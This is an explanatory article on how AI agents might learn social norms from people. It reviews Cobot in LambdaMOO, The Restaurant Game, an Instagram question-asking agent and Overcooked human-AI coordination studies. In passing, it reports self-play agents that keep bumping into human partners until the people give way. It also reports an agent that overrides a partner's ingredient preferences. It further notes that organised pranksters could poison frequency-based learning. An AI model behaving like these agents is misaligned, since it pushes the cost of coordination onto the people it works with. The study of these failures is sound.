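# Can AI systems learn social norms by interacting with people in multiplayer environments, and what could go wrong?

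## What is a social norm, and how could a machine learn one from people?

Social norms are informal rules about how members of a group should behave, such as waiting your turn at a counter or not standing too close to a stranger. Most people never see these rules written down, yet they notice when somebody breaks one and usually let that person know. Setman and Kelly (2020), who survey the psychology of norms, describe how people tend to learn and enforce their community's norms from an early age.

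Artificial intelligence researchers study social norms because machines now act among people in online games, in group chats and on public roads, and no programmer can list in advance what every group expects. One proposal is to let a machine learn norms roughly as a newcomer to a town does, by living among people, watching them and being corrected. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, argue that autonomous systems will have to understand and obey such unspoken rules to fit into society. Whether the proposal works depends largely on what "learning a norm" means, and people use the phrase to mean several different things.

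### Norms and their neighbours

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they hold two beliefs. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough of the relevant group follows it. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the group thinks they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. If people lose either belief, their behaviour should change. Their private opinions of the rule matter much less on this account. Bicchieri points to psychological studies in which people's personal beliefs about what is right predict their conduct poorly, while their beliefs about what the group thinks predict it rather well.

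Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, start from the group instead. For them, social norms are a community's evaluations of behaviour, which mark some acts as good and others as bad, and which people expect any typical member to share. The definition used from here on follows theirs: a social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, kept up by people's reactions to violations. A sanction is a reaction that expresses disapproval and costs the violator something, even if the cost is only a dirty look. (Bicchieri also counts praise and status as sanctions, positive ones. The narrower sense is handier for this subject.)

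The classification has to be shared because scattered individuals can punish effectively only if they agree on what deserves punishment. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) illustrates this with a model in which two buyers deal with one seller, who can cheat either of them. A buyer can punish the seller only by refusing to trade for a round, and a boycott by one buyer costs the seller too little to deter cheating. A boycott by both would be enough, but each buyer has private views on what counts as cheating, so the buyer who was not harmed cannot tell whether to join in. A public classification of the seller's acts solves this problem, provided it agrees with each buyer's own views often enough to make joining in worthwhile.

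A convention, by contrast, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, which each person follows because the others do. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is driving on the right in the United States. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each cell below gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's, in made-up units.

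| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers have two stable outcomes, both keeping left or both keeping right. Game theorists call these Nash equilibria because neither driver can do better by switching alone. The payoffs don't favour either outcome, so the drivers need a shared expectation about which side to use, and a convention supplies it. A norm with sanctions adds little, since a driver who swerves to the wrong side is already worse off, though it may make drivers more careful. Bicchieri notes that people sometimes punish careless slips even where everyone wants to coordinate. She would still call the practice a convention as long as people follow it because they want to coordinate.

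Social dilemmas are harder. In these situations, each person gains by being selfish, but everyone does worse if all are selfish. Two hurried customers who reach a bakery counter at about the same time face such a dilemma.

| | Second customer waits | Second customer pushes |
|---|---|---|
| First customer waits | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| First customer pushes | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each customer does better by pushing, whatever the other does. Pushing gets a customer 8 rather than 6 if the other waits, and 3 rather than 0 if the other pushes. So both push and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by waiting. Expecting the other customer to be polite doesn't help, because pushing is still better when the other waits.

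Suppose the bakery has a norm against pushing in, and glares and complaints reduce a pusher's payoff by 6. Pushing past someone who waits then brings 8 − 6 = 2, which is worse than waiting. If both push, nobody upholds the norm, so neither is sanctioned and each still gets 3. The norm has turned the dilemma into a coordination problem with two stable outcomes (equilibria), in which either everybody waits or everybody pushes. This is Bicchieri's argument, though she ranks the outcomes and gives no numbers. It explains why norms can collapse quickly, because the good outcome lasts only while people expect it to last. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) describe changing the payoffs and selecting among equilibria as the main ways norms do good, and note that real norms often do both at once.

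Written rules differ from norms in how conduct comes to be classified as wrong. Hadfield and Weingast call an order legal when an identifiable person or body announces what counts as wrong, even if ordinary people enforce it, as they largely did in medieval Iceland. A "queue here" sign in a bakery is a written rule, but if customers ignore it without consequences, the bakery has no matching norm. Moral principles differ from social norms because they bind people regardless of what others do. Bicchieri tests for this difference by asking whether other people's behavior is an acceptable excuse. "Nobody else pays" is a tolerable reason for not paying one's dues, but "the other soldiers did it too" does not excuse killing prisoners. She acknowledges that the border between the moral and the social is debatable.

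Social norms can be bad, and even unpopular. One of Bicchieri's examples is honour killing, which families carry out under threat of ridicule and ostracism. She also describes norms that most members of a group privately dislike but still obey, because each mistakes the others' obedience for approval. A machine that learned such a norm from people's behaviour, even perfectly, would learn a rule that most of them would prefer to abandon.

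### Three things called "learning a norm"

In the bakery example, a customer knows the queueing norm if she can say, when asked, that walking past the line is rude. She complies with it if she waits even when she is late for work. Suppose she then travels to a town where the bakeries have no visible line. Customers sit wherever they like, and each arrival asks who came last. To avoid causing offence there, she has to infer the norm from what the others do and from their muttering when she walks straight up to the counter.

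It's tempting to assume that these come as a package. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's mathematical model shows why they don't, because it represents belief in a norm and the motive to obey it as separate quantities. For a single norm, and an act that would break it, their formula comes down to this:

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − (belief that the norm holds × cost of breaking it)

The penalty an agent assigns to breaking a norm measures how strongly it is motivated to obey. For example, suppose jumping the queue is worth 3 to an agent. If the agent is 90% sure that the norm holds and the penalty is 5, the expected loss is 4.5, so it waits. If the penalty is only 2, the expected loss falls to 1.8 and the agent jumps the queue, even though it is just as sure that the group forbids this. If the penalty is 5 but the agent is only 30% sure of the norm, the expected loss is 1.5 and it again jumps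 the queue, this time out of ignorance. An onlooker would see the same act in both cases, but correcting the first requires strengthening the agent's motivation to obey, while correcting the second requires teaching it the norm.

Compliance is also poor evidence of knowledge, because someone can obey a norm by luck if nothing he is trying to do would break it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places an AI agent in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule. To guard against lucky compliance, every trial is arranged so that the shortest route to the agent's goal breaks the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, completed its task without any violations in 44.0% of trials when it had to work out the rule for itself, and in 90.7% when it was told the rule. Most of its trouble therefore lay in finding the rule rather than following it. Quizzes about everyday etiquette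 would miss this difficulty, since a model may have learned the answers from its training text.

One can also infer without complying. A con artist may read a group's norms better than its members do.

Inference is the hardest of these to get from behaviour alone, because the same behaviour can have many explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everybody does it, but it isn't a norm in this sense because people would do it whatever they expected of others. The entry also cites a 1972 study of the Ik people during a famine, when starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share what they caught. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found hardly any and might have missed the sharing norm that the hunters were avoiding.

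Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan address this problem with a learner that assumes the others share some set of norms and otherwise pursue their own interests. It therefore treats an act that seems to go against self-interest as evidence of a norm. It updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that people follow the norm "serve people in order of arrival", and that a hurried customer would wait 95% of the time under that norm but only 30% of the time without it. After seeing one hurried customer wait, the newcomer should raise the 10% to about 26%, then to 53% after a second and 78% after a third. If those customers had not been in a hurry, they would have waited with or without the norm, so their waiting would not have been evidence for it.

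### How human behaviour reaches a learning system

Two kinds of learning system matter here, and they differ greatly in the knowledge they start with. In reinforcement learning, a program (usually called an agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. Nobody tells it which action was right. An agent learning to fetch bread this way would typically start with no concept of a queue. It would learn to push if pushing earned more reward, and to wait if the glares reduced its reward enough.

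A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text, including a great deal about queues, before it interacts with anyone. Its output depends on its weights, the many adjustable numbers set by training, and on its context, the text it is currently given. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples or with rewards, but an ordinary conversation with the model does not change them.

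The most direct way for a machine to learn norms from people is to copy recorded play. In imitation learning, developers record what people did in each situation and train the system to do the same. This captures habits that nobody could have put into words. But violations are rare in a well-behaved group, so the recordings contain few examples of what happens to violators. A system that only copies therefore can't distinguish a norm from a common habit that people don't enforce, such as brushing their teeth.

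People can also give explicit rewards, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The score goes straight into training, so the person in effect acts as a trainer. A sanction instead happens between participants in the shared world, as part of their ordinary dealings. Vinitsky and colleagues use the car horn as their example. Drivers can't report how satisfied they are from second to second, but they can honk at a self-driving car just as they would at a person. In this scheme, a driver who could have honked and didn't is treated as having approved. But drivers also honk to warn one another of danger, so the learner has to work out from the situation whether a honk was a reproach, and for what.

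A language model can learn from corrections that stay in the conversation. If someone in a group chat objects to a joke, the objection enters the model's context and can shape its next message without changing its weights. The models in NormGym learned this way. Each kept in its context its last ten steps, a running record of the violations it had seen, and its current guess at the rule in plain words. Such learning is quick, but it disappears with the context unless somebody saves the text. A developer may save it and train on it later. Updating a deployed system from its continuing contact with users, whether immediately or in batches, is called live learning.

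Curated data consists of examples that someone selected, wrote or labelled before the system was trained on them. Social Chemistry, for example, pairs everyday situations with rules of thumb written by people. The system therefore learns from human judgements that have already been filtered, and experiments are needed to show whether this works better than learning from live interaction.

### What makes an environment multiplayer

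A multiplayer environment is any setting where several participants act on one another, such as a game, a virtual world or a group chat. The participants need not all be human. In NormGym, the neighbours are scripted programs that follow planned routes. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learn among other artificial agents, and they signal disapproval by firing a "zapping beam" at one another. Experiments like these can show whether a machine can interpret sanctions. They are weaker evidence that it could interpret sanctions from people, which are often late, inconsistent or too subtle to notice.

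An assistant can learn less about norms from talking with one user than from a group chat. If a lone user dislikes an answer, the assistant can't tell whether it broke a shared rule or only went against that person's taste. In a group chat, it could see whether others join in the complaint, defend the offender or change the subject, and it could learn from corrections aimed at someone else. Pooling a million private chats doesn't solve this problem, because it only averages the reactions of people who never saw one another react.

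## What have agents learned from people in online communities?

Researchers put learning programs into online communities long before chatbots became common. In three well-documented projects, the programs learned from ordinary users who had come to chat, play or post photographs and had no obligation to help. One program trained in a text-based virtual world for five months in 2000. Another, in 2007, learned from recordings of thousands of short online games. The most recent spent eight months asking strangers questions on Instagram.

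All of the agents learned something. But a program can seem to fit in because it has picked up a few people's personal tastes, or a script, meaning the usual course of events in a familiar situation such as a restaurant visit. Neither is a norm, because people may not mind when somebody ignores a taste or departs from a script.

### Cobot in LambdaMOO

Pavel Curtis founded LambdaMOO in 1990 at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory. It is a text-only virtual world in the form of a large mansion. Users type commands to walk from room to room, and everybody in a room sees what the others say and do. Users can also act on one another with verbs. For example, typing "comfort buster" displays a line on everyone's screen saying that the user comforts Buster. Users invented most of these verbs themselves, and many of the regulars had known one another for years.

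*Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that connected to LambdaMOO like any human user. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held between five and twenty people. The researchers first had it count who did what to whom and answer questions about the counts, such as who acted most like the person asking. After this service opened, users directed more than 50 in every 1,000 actions in the room at Cobot, up from about 3.

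The counts also let Cobot imitate people. LambdaMOO users like to "zap" each other with static electricity, which from some people is a friendly greeting and from others a sign of extreme displeasure. When a user hugged or zapped Cobot, the program looked up how others had responded when that user did the same to them, and responded likewise. If it had no such record, it fell back on what people had done in similar cases. Cobot learned this modest social skill purely by watching. Isbell and colleagues don't report how often the borrowed responses were right, and the method only let Cobot react to people, not start interactions.

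To change that, the designers turned to reinforcement learning. From 10 May to 10 October 2000, as Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot*, a shorter paper on this experiment, the program chose among nine actions every few minutes:

- stay silent;
- start a topic (four actions), by announcing that it wanted to discuss sports, or politics, or by quoting a sentence from the sports or the politics pages of the *Boston Globe*;
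- start a "roll call" (two actions), a local word game in which somebody announces, for example, "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who feels the same way joins in. Cobot took either a noun or a verb phrase from the recent conversation;
- comment on the state of the room, as in "It sure is quiet";
- introduce two users whom it had never seen interact.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot credited the resulting number to whichever of its nine actions it had taken last. It also counted verbs that users already used on one another, treating a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment. These verbs were the closest thing in the experiment to real social reactions, whereas "reward" and "punish" were commands for training Cobot. But hugs and spanks were noisy signals. People sometimes spanked in fun, and some users were reacting to an answer Cobot had just given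 them, which changed the score of its last action even though the two were unrelated.

Cobot learned a separate policy for each user, based only on that user's feedback. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The situation included how busy the room was, how many of the user's usual companions were there, and whether somebody had recently started a roll call. When several users were present, Cobot drew its next action from a mixture of their policies.

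Cobot's designers chose this design partly to speed up learning. Cobot received fewer than 700 pieces of feedback a month, and the designers thought users would stop giving feedback if they saw no effect. A single policy would have had to learn from this small amount of data how the presence of each of some 250 people changed the situation. The designers also expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training, and they didn't want those people to decide how Cobot treated everybody else. This precaution also helps against hostile users.

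A few enthusiasts gave Cobot much of its feedback. Cobot took 63,123 actions in five months, and users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer and 15 did so 50 times or more. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

For most users the learned policy stayed close to where it had started, with each action at a probability of about 1/9 (0.11), because their reactions were too few, or perhaps too inconsistent, for Cobot to learn from. User M's policy chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but the resulting policy still clearly favoured comments on the room, at 0.38. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these preferences whenever M or S walked in and returned to a more even mixture when they left. So a program can learn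 something usable from fewer than a hundred reactions if they are consistent.

Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues argue that this wasn't a sign of failure, as it would be in most reinforcement learning, because satisfied people stop commenting. For example, a hypothetical user might like only roll calls. At first, 2 in every 9 of Cobot's actions are roll calls, and she gives one point to half of them, so the average reward is 2/9 × 1/2, or about 0.11. Later, 99 in every 100 actions are roll calls, but she takes them for granted and rewards only one in twenty, so the average is 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. The average has fallen by more than half even though Cobot is now doing almost exactly what she wants.

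Isbell and colleagues also blame changes in people's tastes. LambdaMOO users valued novelty, and features that delighted them at first often became irritating. One user especially disliked roll calls when Cobot kept repeating the same one. So a program in such a community is learning preferences that change, partly because of what the program does, though the designers found this effect hard to measure.

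They therefore judged Cobot by whether its policies matched the pattern of rewards that people had given, and for User M the match was nearly perfect. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm works, but a weaker test of whether Cobot still pleased people. If M had tired of roll calls without giving feedback about it, the match would have looked just as good. M and S both gave less feedback of both kinds over time, which could mean that they were satisfied or that they had grown bored of training Cobot.

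LambdaMOO had its own norms about privacy and about "spam", unwanted text that clutters a shared room. Isbell and colleagues write that much of the work of introducing Cobot went into learning these largely unwritten rules. Before Cobot entered the Living Room, Isbell spent several months on LambdaMOO as an ordinary user, making friends, learning the etiquette and raising the idea of such a program. The team then built what they had learned into the software. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence and didn't repeat conversations word for word. Users could generally ask only about themselves, and Cobot whispered the answers unless they asked for them aloud. A command removed a user from its statistics. To reduce spam, the designers limited how often Cobot could act unprompted, after tuning the rate with a few friendly users in a private room.

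Even this was not enough, because users expected to be able to silence any object that wasn't human. The designers added a "silence" command that stopped Cobot from speaking aloud for a while. People could still fill the room with text by querying it repeatedly, so the designers eventually let a group of regulars order Cobot to ignore particular individuals. Some residents still complained that there was more spam and that the Living Room had changed. Others had begun competing to rank higher on Cobot's list of favourite playmates.

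Cobot's reinforcement learning captured only individual tastes because the software had no place to store a rule for the whole community. If everybody in the Living Room had objected to stale roll calls, Cobot would have had to learn this from each person separately, and it would have treated the next newcomer as having no opinion. Cobot's designers learned the group's norms themselves, without machine learning.

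### The Restaurant Game

Jeff Orkin and Deb Roy of the MIT Media Lab took almost the opposite approach, pooling everyone's behaviour and ignoring who was who, to learn what people in general do in a familiar situation. *The Restaurant Game* (Orkin and Roy, 2007) describes an online game that pairs strangers anonymously, one as the customer and the other as the waitress. The instructions are vague: the customer is to have dinner and the waitress is to earn money. Players type whatever they like and can pick up, sit on or bite nearly anything. Between February and June 2007, 3,355 people completed 5,200 games. A typical game lasted ten minutes and contained about 85 physical actions and 40 lines of dialogue.

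From the logs, a program built what Orkin and Roy call a Plan Network, a statistical model of what usually follows what. It begins by listing every distinct action, along with who did it, to which object and in what circumstances, so that a seated customer who picks up a half-eaten salad from a table counts as one kind of action. Then it merges objects that people treat alike. Salmon and steak end up together because customers eat both and waitresses fetch both from the counter. This reduced 11,206 actions to 7,086. Finally it counts sequences:

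probability of the next action = games with the whole sequence ÷ games with the sequence up to that point

In Orkin and Roy's example, a customer sits down and then looks at the menu in 3,000 games, and eats next in 1,000 of them. The network therefore gives eating a probability of about 0.33 after those two steps. It estimates probabilities for words in the same way, and it reserves a little probability for sequences it has never seen. Combining these estimates gives a score for how likely a whole game is. Nobody had to label the training games as good or bad.

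To test whether the network's scores matched human judgment, Orkin and Roy held back 300 games and asked ten people to rate 30 each, from 1 (nothing like what people do in a restaurant) to 7 (a perfect example). The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.576, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is respectable, particularly since the judges had real restaurants in mind and the network had learned only from the virtual one. Orkin and Roy then classed a game as typical if the network's score for it was above 0.04. The results below leave out 51 games that the judges rated as neutral.

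| | Judges found it typical | Judges found it atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Network found it typical | 99 | 32 |
| Network found it atypical | 33 | 85 |

The network correctly classified 75% of the typical games and 73% of the atypical ones. About a quarter of the games it classified as typical (32 of 131) looked odd to a person. Its real performance may be slightly worse, because Orkin and Roy seem to have picked the cut-off after looking at a plot of these same games.

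Many players misbehaved. Some stole the cash register, and one pair cooperated to fill the restaurant with pie and beer. Orkin and Roy argue that such antics "wash away statistically" among the larger number of ordinary games, but their own figures cast some doubt on this. Judges rated only 132 of the 300 test games (44%) as typical and 117 (39%) as atypical.

The antics were filtered out mainly because they were so varied. When Orkin and Roy drew the network as a diagram, they left out the least likely 35% of games, and then every step from one action to another that appeared in less than 6.5% of the rest. If 40 of 100 remaining games each contained one prank, spread evenly over 20 kinds of prank, each kind would appear in two games, or 2%, and be left out. If all 40 pairs of players had chosen the same prank, it would appear in 40% of games and the diagram would show it as normal restaurant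 behaviour. An honest majority is therefore no protection unless people misbehave independently, and organised abusers coordinate.

A deeper problem with using frequency as a guide to norms is that people don't enforce every common habit or object to everything rare. For instance, waitresses seldom picked up the decorative fruit bowl in the kitchen. When they did, they usually put it on a table, in some games as a gift from the house, and one customer complimented the bananas. The network rates fetching the bowl as highly unlikely but has no way to mark it as harmless. It also gave low scores to some normal games because the players chatted about things outside the restaurant and used unfamiliar words.

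The network failed to flag the pie-and-beer game because ordering a pie is normal, and it didn't detect that the pair had ordered far too many. It also had trouble with customers who walked out without ordering, eating or paying, although paying is surely among the most strictly enforced norms in any restaurant. The network can't detect missing actions, and its best version used only the three previous actions, so by the time a customer reaches the door, any payment may be too far back to count. It did flag one customer who grabbed the cash register and left without paying, and another who revealed in conversation that he hoped to dodge the bill and take the waitress home. The second customer's physical actions looked fine, but his words lowered the score.

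The Plan Network learned a typical script. In one respect this is closer to a norm than Cobot's policies were, because the players shared the script. They knew it from real restaurants, and thousands of strangers produced much the same sequence without any chance to agree on it. But the network did not represent disapproval. If a waitress protested at a theft, the logs recorded her protest in the same way as any other words.

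Orkin and Roy then built characters that could take part in the game. Their first system, described in *Automatic Learning and Generation of Social Behavior from Collective Human Gameplay*, used data from over 11,000 players. More than 15,000 people had played by the time of *Capturing and Generating Social Behavior with The Restaurant Game*. The program played a waitress or customer by copying one recorded game at a time. A set of checks made it switch to another recording when its human partner did something unexpected, or when its next move was impossible or statistically unlikely. The check for unlikely moves used the Plan Network, and it kept the character from copying the strangest things that people had done.

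The characters still made mistakes, because the program compared words and actions only on the surface and had no information about what they meant. Orkin and Roy decided that people would have to annotate some of the previously unlabelled logs to explain what the players were doing, and acknowledged that the process would no longer be fully automatic. In his doctoral thesis, *Collective Artificial Intelligence*, Orkin (2013) thanks a hired team for hundreds of hours of this work. They tagged larger events and connections between distant moments in a game, which counting short sequences had missed. On his project blog, Orkin (2013) describes a team of seven people he had found on the internet, none of whom knew anything about AI.

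### Questioning strangers on Instagram

Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) returned to live learning, on a far larger scale, in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*. Their agent commented on public Instagram photographs with questions, such as what kind of dessert was in the picture. Each question opened with "We are a computer science research project." The researchers used the answers to train a model that answers questions about images. The agent therefore had to learn both what the image model couldn't yet answer and which questions strangers were willing to answer.

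The second task is unusual. Standard methods of choosing what to ask, which go by the name of active learning, assume a helper who will answer anything. People on Instagram have no such patience, so Krishna and colleagues gave the agent a reward with two parts:

reward = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The interaction reward came from a program that estimated how likely a question was to get an informative answer, based on how people had responded to earlier questions. The knowledge reward was the image model's uncertainty. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two rewards. The table below uses invented scores for three questions of the kinds the agents asked, with α set to 0.5.

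| Question | Likelihood of an answer | Model's uncertainty | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the shirt? | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Are these tools for a left-handed or a right-handed person? | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| What kind of flowers are these? | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

An agent rewarded only for getting answers (α = 1) would ask about the shirt, and one rewarded only for gaining knowledge (α = 0) would ask about the tools. The combined reward favours asking about the flowers, which people can identify but the model can't.

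Krishna and colleagues tested these alternatives in practice. The combined agent asked 236,000 questions, and the share that got an informative answer rose from 22% to 33% over that time. The agent with only the knowledge reward asked longer and harder questions, and its response rate dropped to 12.3%. It posted nearly 275,000 questions and got about 30,000 answers, while the combined agent got about 70,000. The agent with only the interaction reward achieved the highest response rate by shifting to easy questions about colours and the time of day, but the answers didn't improve its image model. On a separate set of questions about social media pictures, the combined agent's image model reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for the knowledge-only version.

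The agent also needed preparation before it interacted with people. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds of millions of attempts to search all possible sentences, and people would have given up on the agent long before that. So the designers first taught it a small range of realistic questions to choose from. Another version, which was free to adjust its wording as it went along, became incoherent. As its questions got worse, fewer people replied, so it had even less to learn from. Krishna and colleagues stopped it when its response rate had fallen to 6%.

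For comparison, the researchers paid people to rewrite the agent's questions to get more replies. The rewritten questions had a reply rate of 37%, a little above the agent's 33%. This comparison slightly favours the agent, because the editors had to keep the point of each question, whereas the agent could improve its rate by asking about something else. By the end, it was in fact asking more about what things were made of, what colour they were and whether some object was present, and less about how many there were, what people were doing and why.

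Krishna and colleagues take a higher response rate to imply a better understanding of the community's implicit norms. This uses "norms" too broadly, because asking a stranger to count the cars in a photograph is slightly tedious for the stranger but doesn't break a rule, and nobody would think worse of the person who asked. The agent learned how willing people were, on average, to answer various kinds of question. This is again a matter of taste, although the agent pooled the tastes of a very large crowd, whereas Cobot kept each person's separate. The agent may also have picked up some real norms. For example, people might find "Why is the man wearing gloves?" nosy, which would help explain why such questions got fewer responses. But these questions also take more effort to answer, and we can't use response rates to separate the two explanations.

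The agent counted every question that brought no new information as a failure. This solved the shortage of feedback that had held Cobot back, because each of the 236,000 questions taught the agent something, whether or not anyone reacted. The problem is that the agent didn't distinguish between a stranger who never saw the question, one who found it dull and one who took offence. Even an angry reply would have counted the same as no reply if it didn't contain an answer.

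Silence also meant something different on Instagram than in LambdaMOO, where, if Isbell and colleagues are right, Cobot's most devoted trainers went quiet because they were content. Vinitsky and colleagues' scheme for self-driving cars likewise treats the absence of a honk as approval. Both interpretations are plausible in the settings where they were applied, but a program that interpreted silence this way on Instagram would conclude that the strangers who ignored it were mostly happy with its questions.

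One clear norm on Instagram was not to post rude or offensive comments under other people's pictures. The agent didn't learn it there, because workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, checked every question before it was posted and rejected any that might offend. Krishna and colleagues were right to take this precaution with members of the public who hadn't agreed beforehand to take part, but it gave the agent little chance to see how people on Instagram react when somebody is rude to them.

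## Must an agent learn from human play to fit in with people?

Cobot and the Instagram agent each spent months learning from the public. In self-play, an agent practises with copies of itself instead, so it can play millions of games without involving people. This method has produced programs that match or beat expert humans at chess, Go and poker. If it also produced good partners for people, developers wouldn't need human data, and agents would meet people only after training.

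### Why a strong player can be a poor partner

Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player gains exactly what the other loses. A program can therefore plan for the most damaging reply, and any other reply only helps it. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, as *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the program expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative one, the players share a score, and the program aims for 8 points, which depends on the human choosing well. If the human chooses badly, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

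Even a partner who makes no mistakes can cause trouble by following a different convention. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess.

Suppose two conventions, A and B, have the same payoffs as keeping left and keeping right on the narrow road. Partners score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Self-play favors neither convention, and one agent trained this way happens to learn A, but 90% of people use B. The table compares this agent with three others, and the last column assumes that people stick to their habits.

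| Agent | Score with its own copy | Score with people, one meeting | Average over ten meetings with the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play: always A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fitted to human data: always B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opens with A, then copies the partner | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Opens with B, then copies the partner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

All four agents look perfect when their designers test them with copies of themselves. The third agent never saw human data, yet over ten meetings it does slightly better than the agent that always plays B, because it responds to what its partner does. So an agent can make up for a bad first guess if it adapts quickly and the first mistake does little harm, but it can't at a junction where drivers meet only once, because the outcome there depends entirely on the first guess.

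### Learning to share a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup. One of the five kitchens is a narrow ring where the cooks block each other unless they both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Choosing a direction there is almost the same problem as choosing between A and B.

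The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the recordings in two. They trained an imitation model, a program that predicts what a person would do next, on each half. The new agent trained first by self-play and then increasingly with one of these models. The other model stood in for a human in tests. The researchers compared the new agent with two agents trained without human data, one by pure self-play and one in a group of three agents.

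The rivals did very well when paired with their own kind but far worse with the stand-in, where they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better rival in the other two. Its overall lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred studies).

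That result leaves out 41 games, in which either something broke or participants weren't trying to cook. Some people apparently wanted to see how the AI would react if they got in its way. With these games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), though the lead over the group-trained agent held up. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of coordination, but people will surely test a deployed agent in the same way.

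In the ring-shaped kitchen, the rival agents usually acted as if traffic would move in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and would wait there for a soup while its human partner filled the other. Many participants noticed these habits and adjusted, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. The team score doesn't measure who adapted, so a human who learns to step aside for an agent that won't yield earns the same points as one whose partner makes room.

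The benefit of human data might instead have come from the imitation model's erratic play, which forces an agent that practises with it to cope with many situations. If so, any erratic partner might work as well. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but they allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind pursued this possibility with a method they call Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that different agents could settle on different conventions. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the partners couldn't change, the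 new agent had to adapt to them.

The main comparison was between the Fictitious Co-Play agent and an agent trained on a human model using Carroll and colleagues' method. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than any others (p < 0.001). People also preferred it to the agent trained on a human model, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.047). The human data still helped, since the agent trained on it again beat plain self-play.

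Human data may still be useful in the kitchen. The rival agent learned from only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen, and it practised with one crude model of a person rather than 96 different partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

Their tests with artificial partners also show which kind of variety mattered. The figures below are average deliveries per game, in games somewhat longer than the ones people played.

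| Partners used in training | Deliveries with a stand-in for a human | Deliveries with an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, each at three stages of training | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 3.2 |

An agent trained with 32 experts, which presumably followed several conventions, made less than half as many deliveries with the stand-in as one that had also trained with beginners. Human players in the study spent much of their time standing still, as beginners do. So the agent that had trained with both was probably a good partner largely because it could work with slow cooks, and only partly because it was flexible about conventions. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the stand-in from 8.4 to 10.6, but going to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

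Training an agent with varied partners helps little if they all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes, although onion soup earns more. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's actions and added onions, and the mixed soups were worth nothing. All its training partners had pursued the highest score, so it had never trained with one that had other preferences. Strouse and colleagues had warned that any method without human data may produce a bad partner if people approach a task differently from what its reward implies.

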